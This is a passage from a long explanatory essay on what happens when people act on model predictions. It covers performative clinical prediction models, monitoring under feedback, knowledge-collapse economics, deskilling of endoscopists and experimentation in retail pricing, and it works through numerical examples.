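Vaid's scenario assumes that hospitals retrain their models, and many apparently don't. Saelmans and colleagues searched the literature from 2010 to the start of 2024 and found 37 papers describing 56 prediction models that hospitals and clinics had put into use. Only seven models (13%) had been updated, four by recalibration, which adjusts the forecasts to match recent outcomes, and two by removing inputs. The true share may be higher, since a hospital can update a model without publishing a paper about it. But if it is close to 13%, outdated models are a more common problem in medicine than models retrained on data that their own predictions changed.

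The reviewed papers also provide little evidence about patients' outcomes. Researchers had assessed the effects of 38 of the 56 models, and eight of those assessments compared the periods before and after the model was introduced. Such comparisons can make a model seem responsible for an improvement that would have happened anyway. Saelmans and colleagues found no pragmatic randomized trials, which compare patients under ordinary working conditions. They also suspect that models with no benefit are less likely to be published.

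Some evidence from live systems is encouraging. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes TREWS, a sepsis warning system that earlier studies had linked to fewer deaths in hospital and less organ failure. Clinicians ordered antibiotics sooner and more often after its alerts. Whether they responded to an alert depended on their previous experience with the system, so its effect on the records is likely to change over time.

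Other evidence supports step 4, the claim that the world changes. Sepsis alerts began to behave differently during the first wave of COVID-19, and one hospital temporarily turned them off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Feng and colleagues tested their monitoring method on real surgical records, using a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. During the pandemic, the method raised an alarm about a version of the calculator that was not retrained, while a continually retrained version kept its forecasts in line with outcomes. However, the test doesn't separate the pandemic's effects from any effect of doctors acting on the calculator.

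### Forecasts that come true because doctors act on them

The sepsis warning looks less accurate than it is because doctors try to prevent what it predicts. A model can also look more accurate than it is, when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example. A system predicts that certain cancer patients will do badly, doctors offer them palliative instead of curative care, and the results confirm the prediction.

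van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. In their hypothetical example, a medical center wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumor is growing, and reserves the treatment for patients with the best forecasts, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withdraws treatment from the patients whom it would have helped.

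To see the effect on the model's score, suppose that there are 100 patients of each kind and that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumors but raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% for fast-growing ones.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with good forecasts get it |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumors | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumors | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
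| AUC of the model | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It is one of the most common measures of a medical model. Here it rises because 20 more deaths make the two groups easier to tell apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model's AUC can't fall after deployment under three conditions: doctors used to treat everyone or no one, they now treat only patients with a good forecast, and the treatment harms neither those patients nor the rest. This holds however accurate the model was on the old data. In their numerical experiments, AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 even though using the model harmed patients and the treatment effects weren't unusually strong.

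A rising or falling AUC can therefore mean either harm or benefit, depending on whom doctors treated before.

| Patients whom doctors now treat | Before the model, doctors treated | If AUC rises, the model has | If AUC falls, the model has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good forecast | Everyone | Harmed patients | Helped patients |
| Those with a good forecast | No one | Helped patients | Harmed patients |
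| Those at high risk | Everyone | Helped patients | Harmed patients |
| Those at high risk | No one | Harmed patients | Helped patients |

The sepsis warning belongs in the last row, because doctors began to treat high-risk patients early and the model's score fell. The table assumes that the model sorts patients into just two groups and that the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to find out afterward whether a model did harm, and don't recommend it as a substitute for proper testing.

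Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is more revealing. The cancer model forecast 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, and 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either treatment decisions haven't changed or they have changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect, so the model has made no difference to anyone's health. A model that is calibrated only before deployment may have helped or harmed patients. More shock or death than it forecast suggests harm, although a change in the patients or in other treatments could also be the cause.

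This clue disappears if the medical center retrains the model. The new version forecasts 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, which is correct as long as they get no radiotherapy, and gives doctors a stronger reason to withhold it. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar cycle with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical example, a model forecasts 9% survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a forecast above 10%. None of these patients gets it, so the retrained model forecasts 0%. If ECMO technology then improves, the hospital's records can't show that these patients would now benefit.

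This is a clearer case of step 6 than the sepsis warning. Patients are worse off and the model's information about what treatment could do for them is out of date, but its forecasts still match the records.

### Diagnoses written after seeing the model's answer

Death and shock happen regardless of what anyone records, but many medical records consist of opinions. If a radiologist sees a model's reading of a scan before writing the diagnosis, and the hospital later scores the model against that diagnosis, the hospital is partly comparing the model's reading with itself.

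Suppose 100 patients have tumors and the model flags 80 of them. Radiologists confirm all 80. Without the model, they would also find 15 of the 20 tumors it missed, but after seeing the word "normal" on the screen, they find only five.

| | Radiologists read alone | Radiologists see the model's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Tumors in the records | 95 | 85 |
| Model's sensitivity according to the records | 84% | 94% |
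| Model's true sensitivity | 80% | 80% |

The model seems to have improved because the radiologists have become worse at catching its mistakes. Challen and colleagues report that people seem most likely to accept a machine's advice and stop looking for other evidence when the machine reports that a case is normal. (Whether radiologists also lose the skill to read scans alone is a separate question.) Retraining on these records would teach the next model that 15 of the 20 tumors this one missed were healthy tissue, compared with five if the radiologists had read the scans alone.

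Statisticians described a related problem in 1983. A patient with a positive test is more likely to get a biopsy, so the records confirm a larger share of the disease that the test detects than of the disease it misses. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, cite this as perhaps one of the earliest examples of performativity. They also list readmission forecasts as an example. Emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient whom the model earlier rated as high risk, and the readmission then counts as a correct prediction.

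A hospital can avoid the problem by scoring the model on events that don't depend on a doctor's opinion, such as death. But treatment affects those events, so the hospital then faces the same problem as with the sepsis warning.

Doctors' judgment can also get into a model's inputs. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, and a model that uses the order as an input can predict sepsis from it, much as the flower chain's database reflected a graduation when a manager ordered 70 bouquets. If doctors start to wait for the alert before ordering the test, the model loses that clue. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) advises hospitals to check whether a model's predictions come before or after signs that clinicians have recognized the illness. It also warns against assuming that a model will do as well where those signs are missing. This is step 1 of the argument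 in a medical setting, and a reason to doubt some impressive test scores.

### Estimating what would have happened without treatment

One fix is to predict a patient's risk under a particular treatment, such as usual care, instead of the outcome in the records. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. A common method gives extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones.

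To see how it works, divide the 100 patients flagged for sepsis into 50 older ones, whose risk of shock without early treatment is 60%, and 50 younger ones, whose risk is 20%. Doctors treat 40 of the older patients and ten of the younger. Of the 50 they leave alone, six older and eight younger patients go into shock, which suggests a risk of 28%. But only ten of the 50 older patients went untreated, so each of them has to stand for five, while each untreated younger patient stands for 1.25. The weighted number of cases is

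6 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 40,

which is the correct risk of 40%.

The method needs enough untreated patients of every kind. If doctors had left only one older patient untreated, that patient would represent all 50, and the estimate would be either 60% or 10%, depending on that patient's outcome. Feng and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this shortage becomes more likely as the model becomes more accurate. Doctors who trust a good model treat nearly everyone it flags, so the hospital loses the variation in treatment it needs for its estimate.

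The records must also contain every factor that affected both the doctors' choice and the patient's risk. Suppose a nurse notices that some patients look gray and confused, doesn't write it down, and gets them treated. The untreated patients are then healthier than their files suggest, so the estimated risk is too low. Nobody can detect this from the records. The study of hotel prices relied on a similar assumption, that its system already reflected what the managers knew. In both cases, the repair becomes less reliable the more people know that isn't in the database.

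Randomized trials avoid this assumption because chance decides who gets the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials in which some caregivers have access to the model and others don't. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials are the strongest test but add that they can take years, during which the model may go out of date.

### Recording who acted on an alert

This kind of estimate is possible only if the hospital knows which patients a model affected. Vaid and colleagues therefore conclude that hospitals may have to record when they use a model to keep building good ones. According to Balcarcel and colleagues, TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect a model's performance.

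A log of alerts and treatments is reliable only if staff keep it accurately. Even then, it records that a patient received antibiotics after an alert, but not whether the doctor would have given them anyway. Adding "received antibiotics" to the model's inputs may make its forecasts even less accurate. Ansari and colleagues explain that treatment often goes to the sickest patients, so an ordinary prediction model may learn that treatment increases risk.

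Their own solution separates the model's effect on doctors from the treatment's effect on patients. The hospital first estimates how much the model changed the overall rate of shock, by comparing how many patients received treatment before and after deployment and multiplying each number by the treatment's average effect. It then corrects the share of alerts that were right:

corrected share = observed share − (change in the shock rate ÷ share of patients flagged).

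Suppose the 100 flagged patients were among 1,000 in the hospital. The model therefore flagged 10% of patients. Early treatment prevented 20 cases of shock, so the hospital's shock rate changed by −2 percentage points. The observed share of 20% is corrected to 20% − (−2% ÷ 10%) = 40%, the share of flagged patients who would have developed shock without early treatment.

The corrected share is only as accurate as the estimated effect of treatment. If the hospital estimated that early treatment had prevented 10 cases instead of 20, the corrected share would be 30%, and it would wrongly conclude that its model had deteriorated. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts, and it covers only models that make a single yes-or-no prediction for each patient. In simulations that met the assumptions, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. The uncorrected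 share of right alerts was off by about 65% when the model increased the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points.

### Watching a model that doctors act on

Hospitals also need to know when a model has really become worse. The CUSUM chart, a standard tool from factory quality control, adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes as new cases arrive and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. If doctors act on the forecasts, an ordinary chart may raise an alarm because their treatment is saving patients, or fail to raise one when the model has become worse.

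In 2022, Feng and colleagues proposed tracking only the patients who received usual care, since no extra treatment changed their outcomes. These patients usually have low forecasts, so a simple average would be misleading. The method instead makes comparisons over time among patients with the same forecast. It is valid if doctors' treatment choices among such patients are unrelated to the patients' remaining risk.

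It is also valid under the weaker condition that the doctors' choices distort the figures by a constant amount. Suppose that among patients with a 40% forecast, doctors leave the healthier ones untreated, and 30% of these go into shock. The figure is ten points too low, but if it later rises to 35% and the gap is still ten points, the real risk has risen by five points. The condition fails if doctors change how they choose whom to treat, as they might if they began to distrust the model and rely more on their own observations. When Feng and colleagues simulated such a change at the same moment as the model's decline, the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%.

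Heavy reliance on the model can also delay detection of a change in risk. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a forecast above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the risk changed mainly among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than when doctors ignored the model, because few of those patients remained in the untreated group. When the risk changed equally at both ends of the scale, reliance made little difference. Retraining the model also delayed alarms, but sometimes for a good reason, since the new version had adapted before the chart had enough data to trigger an alarm.

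Their 2023 paper compares six ways of monitoring a model that predicts readmission, combining three definitions of failure with two sources of data. The model fails if its predictions are wrong too often on average, wrong too often in a particular group, or too extreme for some group of patients. The data come either from ordinary care or from a hospital that assigns follow-up appointments partly at random.

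In simulations where patients' risk changed suddenly, an ordinary chart was sometimes the fastest method to react and sometimes among the slowest. Of the methods that allowed for the doctors' behavior, checking for overly extreme forecasts was the most sensitive. This check can use data from ordinary care, but it then assumes again that the records explain the doctors' choices. Its alarms are also harder to interpret, because they may concern a very small group or a fault that the model had from the beginning.

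Random assignment removes the need for that assumption but didn't always lead to faster detection. It helped when the change affected patients on the treatment doctors ordinarily gave less often, because randomization produced more such cases. When the change affected patients on the more common treatment, randomization left fewer of them to observe, and the alarm came later. Ansari and colleagues add that, in both papers by Feng and colleagues, an alarm shows that performance has changed but not by how much.

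## Do people keep learning once the advice is good?

The losses described so far are mostly gaps in records, and someone on site often still knew what the database was missing. But a florist whose ordering screen is usually right may stop asking customers about their plans, and then nobody in the company knows about an upcoming graduation.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a similar problem for financial markets in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $110 or $90, with equal chances, and a trader can find out which by spending $2 a share on research. If the market price already revealed the answer, research would earn him nothing, so nobody would do any. But without research the price would stay at $100, and a trader who did the research would make $8 a share. In their model, random swings in supply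 keep the price from revealing everything, and traders do research up to the point where it just pays for itself.

The ordering screen has the same weakness if it gets its information about graduations from managers' orders. If its advice is always right, managers gain nothing by asking customers, so they stop asking and the advice stops being right. Grossman and Stiglitz's market recovers because research becomes more profitable as fewer traders do it. Among florists, recovery also depends on whether the manager gets any of the profit from a better order.

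### When learning pays less as knowledge runs out

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a case in which the reward for learning falls as knowledge becomes scarcer. In the model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works or which flowers are in fashion, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as this patient's symptoms or this week's graduation, concerns one case. Knowing about the graduation is of little use to a florist who stocks flowers nobody wants anymore.

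The same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A manager who talks to her customers learns about the graduation and also something about changing tastes, which reaches the other managers. She benefits from the first herself, but her contribution to the second is too small for her to notice any benefit, so she ignores it when she decides how much effort to make. This is a learning externality. AI advice covers only the context-specific part, which was her main reason for making the effort.

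In the version where each kind of knowledge is useless without the other, the value of a decision is

G(X) × G(Y) − effort^α / α.

X is the precision of the shared general knowledge and Y the precision of what the manager knows about her own case. G turns precision into the chance of being close enough to the truth, so G(1) is 68% and G(4) is 95%. The last term is the cost of effort, and α, which is above 1, determines how steeply that cost rises. Her own precision is

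Y = prior + λ × effort + advice,

where the prior is what she would know without trying and λ is how much she learns from a unit of effort. The shared knowledge changes from one round to the next by

next X = 1 / (drift + 1 / (X + pooling × effort)).

Drift is how much the world changes in a round. Pooling combines how much each person's effort adds to general knowledge with how many people share the results. If everybody stopped learning, drift would gradually reduce X to zero.

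Acemoglu and colleagues give no worked numbers, so the table applies their equations with α at 1.2, the prior at 0.5, λ at 2, drift at 0.1 and pooling at 100. It assumes that 0.01 units of effort is an hour a month and that a decision that is right in both respects is worth $100. For each level of advice, the table shows the eventual outcome for a group that starts out well informed.

| Precision of advice | Specific part right, from advice alone | Hours of learning | General part right | Specific part right | Value minus effort |
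|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 52% | 11.2 | 99% | 61% | $54 |
| 0.25 | 61% | 5.1 | 97% | 64% | $60 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 1.6 | 93% | 69% | $64 |
| 0.75 | 74% | 0.2 | 72% | 74% | $53 |
| 1 | 78% | 0 | 0% | 78% | $0 |

Moderately good advice helps, because people save a lot of effort and general knowledge hardly suffers. Beyond a precision of about 0.5, better advice makes the group worse off. Just below a precision of about 0.79, people still get the general part right 55% of the time. Above it, the group's general knowledge eventually runs out, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse.

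People could easily miss this for years. When advice with a precision of 1 first arrives, the value of a decision jumps from $54 to $77, because people still have the general knowledge that earlier effort produced. The value then takes about a dozen rounds to fall back to $54, so an evaluation in any of the early rounds would make the AI look like a great success.

### Why the elasticity has to be above four

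Whether knowledge can collapse depends on how much less effort people put into learning when the reward for learning falls. Economists measure this with the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. In this model it equals 1 / (α − 1), so it is 5 in the example. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a collapse can sustain itself only if the elasticity is above 4.

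This number arises because, as general knowledge shrinks, the effort people make and the effort needed to maintain that knowledge fall at different rates. Suppose general knowledge is already scarce and X falls to a quarter of its level. The chance of getting the general part right then halves, and so does the reward for learning about one's own case. Maintaining the smaller stock takes 1/16 of the old effort. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to 1/32 of its old level, so the stock shrinks again. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls only to 1/8, so the stock recovers.

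Above 4, the same advice can lead to two outcomes. In the example with a precision of 0.75, a group that starts out getting the general part right more than about 36% of the time climbs to 72%, and a group that starts below that loses all its general knowledge. Below 4, advice still reduces general knowledge, but the group always settles at some level above zero.

Sharing knowledge more widely makes a group more resilient. If ten times as many people pooled what they learned, the collapse threshold in the example would rise from a precision of 0.79 (advice that is right 74% of the time) to 1.35 (83%). The gains diminish quickly, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the number of people.

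### The case for blurring the advice

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a regulator could make people better off by adding random noise to very accurate advice. In the example, noise as large as the advice's error cuts its precision from 1 to 0.5, and the long-run value of a decision becomes $64 instead of zero. If knowledge has already fallen too far, they propose withholding the advice until knowledge recovers, then permanently capping the advice's precision. With a cap of 0.5, the regulator in the example would need to withhold advice only if people got the general part right less than about 9% of the time.

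This is surprising because no individual would choose noisier advice. Given the current level of general knowledge, everyone makes better decisions with more precise advice. The noise helps only because it leads people to learn things that benefit others.

The argument also depends on Acemoglu and colleagues' choice to judge a policy by its average result over an endless future, which gives the transition no weight. In the example, unblurred advice gives better results than blurred advice for the first five rounds. If a round is a year, a company might reasonably prefer those five years and plan to revise the system later. Blurring a sepsis alert would also mean that some patients die this year so that doctors know more in the future.

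Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call the remedy politically unrealistic because no developer gains by making its own product worse and regulators would struggle to define accuracy. They prefer the model's other remedy, better pooling of what people learn.

### Duty, habit and other reasons to learn

Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure the elasticity of learning effort, on which a collapse depends. Kallel and El Louadi call it the most important target for future measurement and expect it to vary between occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licenses, reputations and legal liability to protect, so they may keep learning even when a machine answers well. Effort is more likely to collapse where people learn only to finish a task and nobody checks. Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that required years of medical training may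 make effort less elastic. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from their research center, the MIT Stone Center, explains that where learning is "sticky" in this way, AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it.

The best field evidence of a withdrawal comes from programming. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues in which activity on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But the programmers may have solved the same problems in private chats. In that case they were still learning but no longer leaving a public record, a loss that is easier to reverse. Kallel and El Louadi suggest following teams that adopt AI assistants at different times, and counting people who contribute less separately from those who stop.

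They also object to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, and point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An assistant could also help a programmer turn a one-off fix into documentation that others can use. Acemoglu and colleagues consider both possibilities in extensions of the model. If AI produces some general knowledge, knowledge never falls to zero, though better advice still reduces it. If AI helps people pool what they know, better advice still drives general knowledge toward zero unless pooling improves fast enough.

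The equations also assume that the advice stays equally precise however little people learn, and this assumption matters more for optimizers. Kallel and El Louadi list a decline in the quality of AI recommendations among the model's predictions, but in the original equations only people's ability to use the recommendations declines. A forecast trained on managers' orders, however, gets worse as managers stop learning, so a manager who checks for herself gains more. That could bring back the recovery in Grossman and Stiglitz's market.

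### Good advice and worse decisions

Even before anyone's knowledge declines, a sensible person can make worse decisions with good advice than without it. Suppose a florist thinks there is a 50% chance of a graduation this week. An order of 70 earns $420 if there is one and $120 if there isn't, while an order of 40 earns $240 either way. She can find out by calling the school, but she dislikes making the call as much as losing $50.

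Without AI, the call is worth the $50 of bother because it raises the shop's expected profit from $270 to $330. With an AI forecast that is right 80% of the time, calling would add only $24 if the AI predicts a graduation and $36 if it predicts none, so she no longer calls. The shop earns $300 on average, $30 less than before, but she is $20 better off because she avoids the bother. Her order also contains no information that the AI didn't already have.

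Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, worked out when advice can lower the quality of decisions in this way. They measure quality without counting the person's effort, as a head office would, and assume that finding out takes less effort or money when one is already nearly sure. They proved that, under this assumption, advice never makes decisions worse on average if there are only two possibilities, such as a graduation or no graduation. The florist's phone call doesn't fit this assumption, because it costs her $50 however sure she is.

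With three possibilities, advice can do harm even when the assumption holds. In one of the paper's examples, a treatment has a benefit of 1 for the 30% of patients at low risk, 3 for the 10% who are severely ill, and −3 for the 60% it would harm. By the paper's formula, a doctor without AI investigates everyone a little. Out of 100 patients, she treats on average 8.6 of the 10 severe cases, 13.3 of the 30 at low risk and 0.9 of the 60 it would harm, for a total benefit of about 36.

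Suppose an AI then identifies all ten severe patients without a mistake. The doctor treats them, which is worth 30. Treatment would harm two-thirds of the remaining 90 and wouldn't help any of them much, so she doesn't think they're worth investigating further. The patients at low risk go untreated, and the total drops from 36 to 30. Chen and colleagues call this a shutdown. They also found that where advice can do harm, making it more informative can first worsen decisions and then improve them. A company that tests only its best model might not notice that a weaker one does harm.

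### Does bad advice send people back to work?

If advice gets worse as people stop thinking for themselves, some of them should eventually go back to using their own judgment. Two recent models include this effect, and in both the return is incomplete.

In *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), firms choose between human workers and an AI that learns from all past data. The AI mostly repeats what is already in the data, while workers add new information from their own signals. When AI becomes much cheaper, every firm adopts it. The data then deteriorate, the AI becomes less productive, and some firms go back to human workers. In the main simulation, adoption jumps to 100% and later settles at about 70%.

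The 70% figure assumes that AI-generated data have only 8% of the quality of human data. That estimate comes from experiments in which developers trained language and image models on the models' own output, so it is weak evidence about hotel prices or flower orders, where customers keep supplying new information. The model can also produce cycles if AI data are much worse than human data. Good data lead firms to adopt AI, their use of AI degrades the data, and firms then abandon AI again.

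In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) asked whether people are better off after such a correction. In their model, two people share the benefit of a joint product equally. Each can do the work, leave it to AI or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort than working, but the AI's quality falls as more people use it.

In one of their numerical cases, the product is worth 4.5 if both people do the work, human work costs 2 and using AI costs 1.5. AI is as good as a person when nobody uses it and loses 2 units of quality if everyone does. The average result when a share x of people use AI is

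2.5 + 0.5x − 2x².

| Share of people using AI | Average result per person |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.50 |
| 12.5% | 2.53 |
| 25% | 2.50 |
| 50% | 2.25 |

AI use rises until half the people rely on it, then stops. At that point, someone who goes back to doing the work puts in 0.5 more effort and gets 0.5 more in return, so she has no reason to switch. Her partner would also gain 0.5, but she doesn't count that. Everyone ends up 10% worse off than before AI existed, even though falling quality sends people back to doing the work. Baumann and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in any task that people would do without AI and that some still do themselves in the end.

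They also found that habit can make this worse. If people who use AI to transcribe meetings carry the habit over to writing scientific papers, more of them use it there than that task alone would justify.

These corrections work only if people can tell that quality has fallen. In Baumann's model, people copy whoever is doing better, so they have to see who that is. The manager of a flower shop can see 30 customers leave without flowers, but head office sees only that the shop sold everything it ordered. The correction has to come from the manager, and a company blocks it by discouraging overrides. Both models also assume that people who return to a task do it as well as they did before.

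### What happened to endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known test of that last assumption comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. An AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

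Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Afterward, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

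If AI caused the drop, that is evidence against the hope that professional duty keeps people attentive, since these doctors are licensed and liable for what they miss. But the study has no comparison group of centers that didn't introduce AI, and Poland suspended its national screening program at the same time, on January 1, 2022, which freed capacity for patients from the waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues still found a clear drop after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every way waiting-list patients might differ from the others.

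Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. A change in the patients would explain why detection was low both with and without AI after its introduction, but so would a loss of attention that the AI only partly made up for. Budzyń and colleagues favor the second explanation, and add that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less careful. Other details suggest a milder loss. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and rates fell most at the centers where they were initially highest, which could be partly chance.

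A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimeters. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

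| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. After it was gone, neither they nor the experienced doctors differed significantly from where they had started, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high as before, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69. The trials used different measures, but a loss that large doesn't fit the Norwegian data well.

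Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies tested different situations. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Both results could be right if relying on AI dulls a doctor's attention only temporarily. This would also explain why the Polish doctors' performance dropped so quickly, because someone with 28 years of experience is unlikely to lose a skill in three months but could easily get used to waiting for the marker on the screen. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI. It didn't raise their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have disliked using it.

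The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the trial was long enough that the doctors may have improved through practice alone. Practice may also explain why detection without AI didn't decline in a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it reassuring. The evidence so far suggests that AI can make doctors less attentive on the days they work without it, but not that they lose the skill for good. No study has yet followed doctors who learned the job with AI and then worked without it for years. However, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better later results among a few doctors who had trained with it.

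### Who repairs the model?

An optimizer also needs people who can tell when it is wrong. In *Fading Memories*, Gerlach and Lange (2026) examine what happens to that ability inside a company. They contrast machine learning with older software, whose fixed rules preserve what a company once knew. A model trained on old data becomes less accurate as conditions change, so people have to keep repairing it.

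Each repair requires knowledge that employees lose by relying on the model. According to University of Passau's *The AI knowledge trap* (2026), a summary of the study, employees who hand a task such as quality control to a model practice it less and forget how to do it, or they quit. New employees never learn it well. When the model becomes outdated, the company needs experts to choose new training data, check whether the inputs still matter and judge which predictions are wrong. If employees have learned from the outdated model's predictions, they may make the same errors they are supposed to find.

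Staff turnover alone can do a lot of damage. Suppose 15% of the flower chain's 100 managers leave every year and their replacements work only with the ordering screen. After four years, 52 managers remain who have set their own orders. After eight years, 27 remain. If the chain has to rebuild its forecast every four years, it will have about half as many experienced managers to consult each time, even if those who stay forget nothing.

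Gerlach and Lange's study is theoretical and includes no new data, so it doesn't show how often companies fall into this trap. A chain could avoid it where customers' purchases reveal the error without an expert. Purchases wouldn't reveal the error in the order of 40 bouquets, because the bouquets sell out every week. Someone would have to know that a shop near a school should sell more in June, and the people who used to place the orders are the most likely to know that.

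## Ways to keep independent signals, and their costs

When the managers stop setting orders, the flower chain loses one source of information, but it might find others. According to step 5 of the argument, no other source supplies what the managers did. Whether that is true depends on what the chain has lost. It may have lost variation, because every shop decides the same way; independence, because people judge after seeing the recommended number; or effort, because people no longer find things out. A remedy for one of these losses may do little for the others.

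### Departing from the best-looking price

In the pricing example, all 100 shops charged $12, so the chain never learned that new commuters would buy at a lower price. The hotel managers who acted late on advice created price variation by accident, but a company can also create it on purpose. Suppose 50 shops, chosen at random, charge $11 for two weeks. If there are no commuters, each sells 36 bouquets and earns $252 a week instead of $256, so the test costs $400 in total. If there are commuters, and demand falls evenly between $10 and $12, each sells 40. A shop's weekly sales vary by about ten bouquets for other reasons, but the average of 100 shop-weeks is typically off by only one, so the chain would easily notice a difference of four. Not knowing about the commuters was costing the chain $3,200 a week.

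In this example, charging d dollars more or less than the best price costs a shop 4d² dollars a week. Halving d cuts that weekly cost to a quarter, but the chain then needs four times as many shop-weeks to estimate the effect of price equally well. Smaller departures from the best price therefore cost the same in total and take longer.

Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, worked out how much departure is enough. In their simulations, a seller who always charged the best-looking price, like the one in Harrison's model, apparently always settled at a wrong one. Their remedy lets the seller charge the best-looking price unless it falls too close to the average of all past prices, in which case the seller moves to the edge of the forbidden zone. The zone reaches

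√( c × (√(t + 1) − √t) × (t + 1)/t )

on either side of the average after t periods, where c is a constant that the seller chooses. (The square roots inside the brackets suit a straight-line demand curve with steady noise. Other curves need a slightly higher power.)

With c at 1, a shop that reviews its price every week must stay at least 41 cents away from its past average after ten weeks, 27 cents after a year and 15 cents after ten years. If its average after a year is $11 and the price that looks best is $11.10, it charges $11.27 and loses about 11 cents of that week's profit. Its total loss, compared with a seller who knew the best price, grows a little faster than the square root of time, so it roughly doubles when the number of weeks quadruples. In several settings, no method can keep the total loss much lower.

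These results assume that the seller never runs out of stock and that customers' response to price never changes. If step 4 is right and conditions change, the forbidden zone shouldn't keep shrinking. A chain could stop shrinking it at 25 cents and accept a permanent cost of up to about 25 cents per shop per week, or 0.1% of profit.

A company that kept varied records from before the optimizer can experiment less. *Online Pricing with Offline Data* (2019) measures how much the spread in old prices contributes by multiplying the number of records by the variance of the prices. By that measure, 10,000 sales at prices ten cents from the average contribute as much as 100 at prices a dollar from it. Identical prices add nothing to this measure, however many records there are.

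Random departures are an expensive way to find graduations, though. If a randomly chosen shop orders 70 bouquets instead of 40, it loses $120 in nine weeks out of ten and gains $180 in the tenth, an average loss of $90 a week. A manager who hears about a graduation can order 70 only when it is likely to be profitable.

### Leaving five shops to their managers

A holdout keeps that kind of judgment in use. Suppose the chain leaves five of its 100 shops to their managers each week, and these managers earn 4% less profit than the system does. The chain gives up 5% × 4% = 0.2% of its $24,000 weekly profit, or $48 a week. Ordering 70 bouquets in five random shops would cost about $450.

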